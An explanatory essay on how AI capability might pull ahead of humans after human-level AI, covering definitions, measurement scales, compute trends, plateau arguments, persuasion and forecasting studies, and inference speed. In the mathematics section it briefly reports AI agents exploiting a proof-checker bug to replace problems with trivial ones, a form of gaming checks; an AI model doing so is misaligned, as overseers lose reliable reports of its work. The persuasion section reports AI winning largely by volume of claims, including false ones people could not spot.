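# How the gap between AI and human capability could widen after human-level AI

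## What is being compared, and how the gap is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that does most intellectual work about as well as a person. Many of the largest AI organisations now treat it as a target for the next decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues. Once a system reached that level, its owners could run it on faster chips, start thousands of copies, let the copies share what they learn, and have them design a better system. People cannot do these things with their own minds. AI might therefore match human ability and then surpass it, and the capability gap, meaning the difference between what AI systems and humans can do, might become very large.

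The size of the gap depends on which humans the AI is compared with and on the scale used to measure it. A system could be better at diagnosis than each doctor in a hospital and still do worse than the hospital as a whole. The same system's progress could also look steady on one scale and explosive on another.

### Origins of the idea

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965. In a passage that the philosopher Toby Ord quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He compared the machine with the cleverest individual in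 each field and did not ask whether it would also outdo a university or a company.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularised the word "singularity" for this prospect in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also suggested that a faster mind may not be a better one, since a dog's mind that ran very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years would probably still not reach a single human insight.

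The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing group or individual. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. An AI company could plausibly gain speed or add more minds by buying more chips, but quality may require a better system.

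### The human side of the comparison

Genewein and colleagues place AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. This excludes systems that have mastered only one field, such as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go better than any human.

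Genewein and colleagues illustrate the higher bar with a thought experiment in which tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI reliably does better than this group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A group of 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 working years, roughly the effort of a whole specialised research field or a very large corporation. This bar is far above the median person, and much of what other writers call superintelligence falls between the two. Good's machine arguably does, since it beats every individual but might still do worse than a well-run institution. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level in every field, and above it in none, would arguably be a form of superintelligence too.

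Such loose thresholds are tolerable because they treat intelligence as a continuum. Their formal reference point is the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. In symbols,

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. Nobody can compute this sum. It supports the idea that one system can be more intelligent than another in general, and it leaves open how to measure the difference in practice.

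Other authors set different bars for AGI, so forecasters can predict it for different years even if they agree completely about the technology. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a widely used scale by Morris and colleagues, on which a "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the "Competent" level. The median skilled adult can be far better at a given task than the median adult. For example, most people cannot read a chest X-ray at all, while half of those with the skill read it well. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard, requires AI to match both the breadth and the depth of that person's abilities, and expresses the result as a score from 0% to 100%.

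The comparison also depends on how many people are on the human side and what tools they have. Comparing AI with one person suits questions about individual jobs. An organisation is much harder to outperform, because it divides work, catches its members' mistakes and pursues a project for years. The AI side can also be a group. An instance is one running copy of a trained system, and Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances. If one human is compared with such a collective, or one instance with a corporation, the choice of sides partly determines the result.

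The gap also looks different when AI is compared with people who use AI, because they gain part of any advance in AI. Genewein and colleagues consider a definition of this kind, under which a system is superintelligent once it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They do not adopt it. It could set a far higher bar than their own definition if people manage to amplify themselves with AI for a long time. It could also lead readers to conclude wrongly that people would have no role, when people would still be needed to direct such a system towards results they find worthwhile.

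The same difficulty explains the odd choice of 2010. Education and tools make people more capable, so any standard that refers to "human performance" moves over time. In the extreme case, humans could meet every challenge by first building an ASI and then handing it the problem, and no machine would ever count as superhuman. A fixed date removes this circularity. But a gap measured against the experts of 2010 reveals little about how much a scientist with current AI tools still contributes. That gap can widen for years as machines improve, while the gap between AI and scientists who use it stays small.

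Even with the human side settled, the word "level" can mislead, because the abilities of AI systems do not all improve at the same rate. Current models already exceed people in many respects, such as taking in several books in seconds and retaining large parts of the internet. They fall short of AGI because other abilities lag. A system would count as AGI only once enough of its weaker abilities had caught up with the median person, and by then its strongest abilities would have moved further ahead. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, rather than to resemble an average office worker. On those tasks, AI would be ahead of people well before anyone could announce human-level AI.

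The abilities of the strongest systems of late 2026 are markedly uneven. Genewein and colleagues list among recent results a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check. In *AI #196*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, though that claim needs better support than a newsletter. The same issue calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. On more ordinary work, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 put the success rate of agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) working alone at 79% for monitoring model training, 35% for launching it, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Newsroom America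 reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models that same month to design new evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models are not better at everything, either. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but in many ways less useful.

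### The choice of scale

Even if researchers agreed on which ability to compare, it would still be unclear how to put numbers on it, a problem that Ord argues they have largely overlooked. His example is chess. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, which one can infer from the odds that one player beats another. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. If a program gains 100 points every year, its Elo rating rises linearly, but its odds of beating that opponent grow by a factor of about 1.8 each year and are a hundred times higher after eight years. Papers that describe chess progress as linear could just as reasonably describe it as exponential.

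If a measure A grows exponentially, then B = log A grows linearly, even though both describe the same machines. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts this with temperature, where one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. AI research has no such unit. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Claims that the gap is "accelerating" therefore need a stated scale, although Ord shows that some conclusions about runaway growth still hold when the measure is replaced by its logarithm.

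METR's time horizon is the most prominent attempt at a scale with a human meaning. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form the curve is

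p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a human needs, β sets how steeply success falls off on longer tasks, and h is the 50% time horizon: at t = h the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon thus measures the difficulty of a task in human hours. It does not say how long the agent itself works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Progress by this measure has been very rapid. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved nearly everything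 in the test and few long tasks remained that could show where its limit was. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds longer and more open-ended tasks.

The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that we can learn nothing about reliability from a 50% standard, and that software is not general intelligence. *Against the METR graph*, by Nathan Witkin, criticises the tasks because a computer scores them automatically,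 they involve no other agents, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. Witkin concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about wider automation. METR concedes most of the premises. Its human testers have about five years of experience but start each task without context, like a new hire, and it has found that agents do worse on messier work. Witkin's conclusion still seems too strong, since a consistent trend on checkable software tasks is evidence about an economically important kind of work, but the trend is poor evidence about the median person, let alone an organisation.

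Evidence from inside companies suggests how far benchmarks overstate AI's time horizon on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment of his own, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about 20 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Part of the discrepancy may come from the human times used for comparison, because an expert who knows a project can be up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR timed.

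Ord's objection is more fundamental than these because it would apply even to a flawless test. A system could have an infinite time horizon and still have limited abilities. The average number of steps a system completes between mistakes is 100 if it errs once in 100 steps, 1,000 if it errs once in 1,000, and infinite if it never errs. Measured as accuracy, the same progress runs from 99% to 99.9% to 100%, with no jump at the end. Similarly, an agent that never failed at the kinds of task in METR's collection, whatever their length, would have an infinite time horizon. It might still lack creativity or be unable to keep learning from experience or to learn from few examples. Another system could also be far better at the tested skills, solving harder problems with less computing power.

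### Effective compute

Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, many forecasts start from the inputs to AI development. One measure of these inputs is effective compute, which is computing power ("compute") multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a better training method reaches the same performance with a third of the calculations, effective compute triples, just as it would with three times as many chips.

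Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three trends. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Algorithmic efficiency has improved about 3-fold a year, an estimate based partly on the drop in compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years.

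They warn that the true rate could be significantly larger or smaller, because each factor is uncertain, the hardware trend perhaps least, and the errors multiply. For example, one estimate they cite puts algorithmic progress at 6 times a year. That would raise the yearly factor to 22.5 and make the ten-year total more than three thousand times their round figure. If spending stopped growing, the yearly factor would be 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, and even at 4 times a year the total after a decade would be about a million.

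How much ability these totals would produce depends on how ability scales with effective compute. If each further step in ability requires multiplying compute by a fixed factor, exponential growth in effective compute produces only linear progress, but if ability rises in proportion to compute, progress is exponential too. Genewein and colleagues consider both possible, along with anything in between. Ord doubts that compute would be enough for every kind of work. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and where no such check exists, performance might level off below a person's, however much effective compute was available.

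## Whether human level is a natural stopping point

AI developers have trained their systems largely on human writing and judged them largely by comparison with people, so progress might slow as the systems approach human level. Genewein and colleagues consider a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, at least if one counts the combined ability of many AI systems. One argument for their view is that the brain evolved under physical constraints that computers do not share.

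### Brains and computers

Bostrom gave the best-known figures on speed in *Superintelligence*. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor goes through about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while computer parts can exchange optical signals at up to 300 million metres a second, the speed of light. A computer does not necessarily think millions of times faster than a person, because a brain has nearly 100 billion neurons working at the same time, and a program may need many cycles to do what one neuron does when it fires.

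A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on the energy its owner gets from food, but a company can fill a warehouse with chips and build a power station next to it. The brain uses about 20 watts, according to The Quantum Record, so a data centre that draws one gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. Engineers may not be able to get much more out of each joule than evolution did, though. The online essay *Brain Efficiency* estimates that the brain's wiring is within about a factor of ten of the physical limit for signalling, given its layout.

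Lifespan also limits human expertise. A specialist may train for two decades and work for four, and most of what she knows is lost when she dies. The owner of a trained AI system can move it to new hardware when the old hardware fails, and can copy its memory along with its code.

Differences between people also suggest that abilities above the human range are possible. Human brains share nearly the same design and size, yet a few people can do mathematics that most could not learn in a lifetime. If such small variations matter so much, it would be a remarkable coincidence for no other design to do better than the best human brain.

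But some of the brain's constraints may be useful. Genewein and colleagues cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form abstract ideas because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine that can absorb whole libraries is under less pressure to summarise the world in a few concepts, and might never learn to do it well.

### Chess after parity

Chess programs kept improving after they caught up with people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. The two sides then stayed close for some years. Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in 2003. Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006, and programs continued to improve after that match.

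Chess programs and the best human players were evenly matched for about a decade before the programs pulled ahead. Top human ratings have risen little since the late 1990s. Kasparov's peaked at 2851 in July 1999, and Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2882 in May 2014. By 2024 the program Stockfish was rated roughly 3,600 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists, which volunteers compile from games between programs. At face value, a lead of about 700 points means odds of more than 50 to 1. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because programs and grandmasters rarely meet in rated games, but nobody doubts that Stockfish would win.

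Stockfish's record in chess is weak evidence about general ability, since Stockfish can only play chess. A chess program has the complete rules, sees the whole board and receives an unambiguous result after every game. It can play millions of games against itself and learn from each of them, as AlphaZero did. A physician or a manager gets results that are late and hard to interpret, and cannot replay the same case with a different decision. Stockfish's record shows that human level is no obstacle where a program can easily test its own attempts, but it remains open whether human level is an obstacle in most of the work that people do.

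### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the Google DeepMind report, has proposed a reason AI might stall. People arrived at ideas such as force and causality by observing the world, proposing explanations and testing them over many generations. Current models receive these ideas ready-made from text. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot discover a fundamentally new concept, because an agent with experiences must first connect physical reality with symbols. Genewein and colleagues call this the "abstraction barrier" and treat it as an open question. If the barrier is real, a single AI system might surpass people only in speed and memory.

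They illustrate it with a thought experiment in which a developer trains a modern model on as much text as today's models receive, but the text contains only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could derive general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

It is worth asking how far such a model could get. By 1619 Johannes Kepler had published the rule that the square of a planet's orbital period, T², is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun, r³. On a circular orbit the planet's acceleration towards the sun is proportional to r/T². Substituting Kepler's rule gives

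acceleration ∝ r/T² ∝ r/r³ = 1/r²,

which is the inverse-square law of gravity. This is simple algebra, and a model with current mathematical skills could plausibly find it. The idea that the same force pulls on the moon and on a falling apple would be harder, because few of the texts would even raise the question.

General relativity would be out of reach for another reason. Astronomers did not identify the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which Newton's theory fails to explain, until 1859. Newton's contemporaries would also have failed if they had been locked in a library with the same books. The thought experiment thus mixes a lack of concepts with a lack of data. In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a fairer test, in which an AI system is given the information Einstein had in the early 1900s to see whether it comes up with general relativity. He said that the AI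 systems of 2025 clearly could not.

The AI mathematics of 2026 shows how far a system can go with existing concepts. Besides the Navier–Stokes proof and the hundreds of manuscripts mentioned earlier, Genewein and colleagues list a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed advantage of quantum computers. They also list candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponentially long to solve.

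Some of these results are less certain than others. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof and many of the manuscripts have versions in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are still only candidates. OpenAI warned that manuscripts without a formal version could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

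Even a formal proof needs some human scrutiny, because the computer cannot check whether the statement it verified means the same thing as the original conjecture. The checker may also be faulty. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and many others soon copied the trick.

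Even if only the formally checked results stand, it is hard to believe in a general ceiling at the level of the median person or the typical mathematician. The results do not refute Lerchner, though, because people posed the problems and defined the terms used to state them. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing field of ideas and creating a new one. They place AI's achievements so far mostly in the first two categories. If an AI system invented a concept that mathematicians found worth adopting, that would be stronger evidence against the barrier than another proof.

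Lerchner's premise is also disputed. He argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that AI can simulate consciousness but cannot have it. *Computation enables action*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls this claim of impossibility absurd, on the grounds that there is nothing magical about biological brains. Even if Lerchner is right about consciousness, the barrier does not follow. One would still have to show that a system without experiences cannot find useful new concepts in, say, raw laboratory measurements. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI may need to learn in this more interactive way to overcome the barrier.

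Another argument is that groups of AI systems could pass human level even if no single system did. Millions of human-level instances could divide up a problem as a research institute does, and work on it faster. This is persuasive for problems that existing concepts can solve, but less so for problems that require new concepts. Human institutions produce new ideas because at least some of their members can, so a million AI systems that all lack the ability to form new concepts may also lack it as a group.

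### Tasks with little room above people

Another argument for a plateau is that many tasks leave little room to outperform trained people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, and attribute this mainly to speed. They argue that speed hardly matters in most areas, and that where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build a narrow tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest. They also argue that many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random, and that trained people already perform close to that limit.

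Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if those people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply on LessWrong, predicted that both claims would turn out to be false. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, making claims about what it cannot do moot. That objection goes too far, because if an outcome really is random, a more intelligent system cannot predict it either. It is more useful to look at how close people are to the limit.

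*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of persuasion, with four preregistered experiments, 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's position, compared with a neutral chat about something else.

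| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
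| AI models | – | – | About 12.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had good reason to try, since they chose the issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching experiment, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which may be due to chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

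When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It normally answered in under a second with 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted very well how far participants' views shifted. Accuracy mattered less, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

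This result is a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because speed matters a great deal in persuasion by text. It also gives them some support, since the AI was no better than a top debater once it had to write at a human pace. It does not directly test their prediction, because participants gave up nothing by agreeing with a policy proposal.

The fourth experiment came closer. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised an earlier test that used a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity of their own accord. It is also much easier to persuade someone to give away a pound than to persuade them to ruin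 themselves.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had vanished after about four and a half months. All the conversations were typed and took place between strangers. The software prevented people from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for an answer, which may have held them back. A salesperson or politician might also have done better in person.

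Forecasting allows a more exact statement of what irreducible error means. Suppose the information available to a forecaster supports a probability p that an event will happen, and she announces a probability q. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Her average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

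She can remove only the second term. If p is 0.7 and she forecasts 0.6, her expected penalty is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, so a perfect forecaster with the same information would improve on her by less than 5%. This is the situation Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. However, p depends on what the forecaster knows. If further research moved it to 0.9, the unavoidable part would fall from 0.21 to 0.09. An AI system that reads more than people can might therefore forecast better than people who use what they know almost perfectly.

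The best AI forecasters performed close to the level of the best people in 2026 contests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the first two places in the spring Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions on topics such as elections and wars, and that an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Preseen's system also beat every human in a separate finance contest. Luck plays a large part with so few questions, and one of Preseen's entries had dropped to about 40th partway through the summer cup. Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the summer cup and a 95% chance that one would win before 2030.

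Astral Codex Ten also extrapolates from Metaculus's longer-running comparison. It puts the best AI systems at about 31 points in mid-2026, against 36 for leading professionals, with the AI systems improving by 0.9 points a month. At that rate they would draw level in about six months. But the extrapolation assumes steady improvement, so it can't show whether progress will stop just above the professionals' level, which is the point in dispute. If AI systems reach the professionals' level and stay there, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about forecasting. Astral Codex Ten expects a decisive answer within two years. Even at equal accuracy, AI would be faster and cheaper. One system answered a question about the common cold in five minutes for $8, with 212 sources, where a team of human experts might need weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

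### Limits on any intelligence

Some limits would remain however capable AI became. Genewein and colleagues list several from physics. No signal travels faster than light, so a message sent along the Earth's surface to the opposite side of the planet takes at least 0.067 seconds. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Other laws limit the speed of computation and how much information a given space can hold. Experiments on living things or economies also take time that better or faster thinking cannot shorten.

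Chaotic systems such as the weather are hard to predict far ahead because small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the useful forecast by only about ten doublings, or 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add another 20. A superintelligent forecaster could forecast the weather further ahead than current meteorologists, but not years further.

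Computational hardness is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Provably perfect chess would require searching more positions than any machine, including an ASI, could ever examine. Stockfish can't play provably perfect chess either, but it still plays far better than any person. Many hardness results concern the worst case, and good approximations often exist. Genewein and colleagues add that for many problems, nobody can know how good an approximation will be without finding it and running it. Some of the proposed limits, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis, are unproven conjectures. Limits that follow from logic are firmer. For example, no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

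Finally, an intelligent system may lack the necessary information. Astronomers in the 1680s had no measurements that could distinguish Newton's gravity from Einstein's, so a superintelligence with only their records could not have determined which was right. None of these limits depends on what people can do, so none is a reason to expect a plateau at human level. They also do little to help predict particular achievements. Genewein and colleagues note that they do not establish whether an ASI could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

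## Faster thinking

Running a human-level AI system faster could widen its lead over people without making it any smarter. A language model writes its reasoning and its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Serial speed is how fast one instance gets through such a chain of dependent steps. Total throughput is the number of tokens that all the instances on a set of chips write per second. Adding chips and running more copies raises throughput, but does not by itself shorten the time needed for a single long chain of reasoning.

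### What limits the speed of one instance

To write a token, a chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, from its memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through the case of a model with 70 billion weights, or 140 gigabytes, on Nvidia's A100 chip, which can read 2,000 gigabytes a second. The maximum speed is

2,000 GB per second ÷ 140 GB per token ≈ 14.3 tokens per second.

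Reading the weights takes 70 milliseconds per token, and the calculations take less than half a millisecond. The chip's calculating units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and a chip with faster units but the same memory would write no faster. The limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory. (The example is idealised, since 140 gigabytes do not fit on one A100 and an operator would have to split the model across several.)

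The idle units can serve other users. Once the chip has read a weight, it can use it for dozens of conversations almost as quickly as for one, so total output rises steeply while each user's speed barely drops. Eventually the conversations take up so much memory that everyone slows down. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) modelled this trade-off for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, on 128 chips. A single user could get 661 tokens a second. With as many users as the memory could hold, the same chips would produce 1.5 million tokens a second in total, but only 17 for each user. Running one instance at top speed therefore gives up more than 99.9% of the possible output. These figures assume idealised hardware, and real systems would also lose time to software.

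Operators have had little reason to run models faster for human customers. According to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), they usually aim for 50 to 100 milliseconds per token in interactive use. That is 10 to 20 tokens a second, already faster than most people read. An AI system that reasons for hours before anyone reads the result would gain much more from extra speed.

An operator can raise serial speed by reducing the amount of data the chip has to read. If each weight takes up 4 bits instead of 16, the maximum speed quadruples. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) equates this with the bandwidth gained over two generations of chips. A sparse model also reduces the data read, because it uses only some of its weights for each token. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* describes one that uses 49 billion out of 1.6 trillion, or about 3%. Smaller models are faster because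 they have fewer weights to read, though they are usually less capable.

Another method, speculative decoding, is to guess ahead. A small model drafts, say, five tokens, and the large model checks all five in one pass, so it reads its weights once instead of five times. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts the speedup at two to three times, and *The economics of speculative decoding* describes the method as lossless, meaning the output is as good as if the large model had written every token itself. The speedup is smaller where the next words are hard to predict.

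Operators can also spread the weights over more chips, which then read their shares at the same time. But the chips must keep combining their results, and this takes longer the more of them there are. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, derives a simple formula for the time per token:

time = W/(N·B) + 2·k·t·(√N − 1).

Here W is the size of the weights, N the number of chips, B the bandwidth of each chip, k the number of times the chips must combine results for each token, and t the delay per message, about a millionth of a second. For the 70-billion-weight model, k is about 320. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives a bandwidth of 3,300 gigabytes a second for Nvidia's H100 chip. With these values, the model is fastest on about 26 chips, at roughly 235 tokens a second. On 128 chips its speed would drop to about 145, because the chips would spend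 most of their time waiting for one another.

Davies and colleagues estimate about 2,100 tokens a second for a model of the same size on 128 chips. Their figure differs from Erdil's mostly because they assume faster connections between chips. They assume 128 chips can combine their results in 1.5 millionths of a second, while Erdil's formula implies about 20 millionths. In 2024, the fastest commercial service Erdil found for such a model on Nvidia chips produced about 150 tokens a second, so his formula fits that generation of hardware better. Davies and colleagues consider 2,000 tokens a second well within reach of future designs, but think 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts in memory or better algorithms.

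### Measured speeds and human speeds

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote 45 to 52 tokens a second and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 62 to 79, depending on the setting, according to *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5* by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Less capable models can be much faster. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), which reports Artificial Analysis's figures for June, lists 358 tokens a second for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 1,075 for Inception's Mercury 2, which refines many tokens at once instead of writing them strictly in order.

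An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so one token a second is about 45 words a minute. The human speaking and reading speeds below are typical for adults, and the writing speed comes from the debaters in the persuasion experiments described earlier.

| Activity | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Debater composing a typed reply | 34 |
| Person speaking | 150 |
| Person reading silently | 240 |
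| GPT-6 Astra writing (52 tokens a second) | 2,300 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 writing (79 tokens a second) | 3,600 |
| gpt-oss-120b writing | 16,000 |
| Mercury 2 writing | 48,000 |

GPT-6 Astra therefore writes about 15 times as fast as a person speaks and nearly 70 times as fast as the debaters wrote. Models read even faster than they write, because the whole text is available from the start and the chip can process many tokens in parallel.

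The amount of thought behind each token (a unit of text) varies, so GPT-6 Astra's writing speed doesn't show that it thinks 70 times as fast as a debater. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score on its index of general ability, but Astra used 27,000 tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. If both wrote at the same rate, Astra would finish in about a third of the time. Response time can also vary widely within one model. Astra reasoned for nearly six minutes before answering at its highest setting and for three seconds at its lowest, although it wrote at about the same rate at both.

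People do much of their thinking without words. A chess master may see at a glance a good move that a model writes pages of reasoning to find, and a model may state in one line what a person would need an hour to work out. The fairest comparison is how long each takes to finish the same work to the same standard. By that measure, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks the agents complete, a much smaller lead than the table suggests.

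### What speed buys

Even a very large increase in the speed of thought can have a modest effect on a project, because people and machines also have to wait for things. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, and everything else takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

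S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 of them spent thinking. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, those 90 days shrink to 0.9. The other ten remain, so the project takes 10.9 days and goes 9.2 times faster. Even if thinking took no time, the project would still take ten days, so it can never go more than 10 times faster. Most of the benefit comes early, since making thinking only 10 times faster already speeds the project up 5.3 times.

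Pure mathematics is nearly all thinking. If thinking takes up 99% of the time spent on a project, then doing it 100 times faster speeds up the whole project about 50 times, and a year's work takes about a week. This assumes that nobody has to wait for human mathematicians. If people needed 5% of the original time to read and understand the proof, the project would go only about 14 times faster. Proofs that a computer can check would reduce that delay, but people might still want to understand the result before they build on it.

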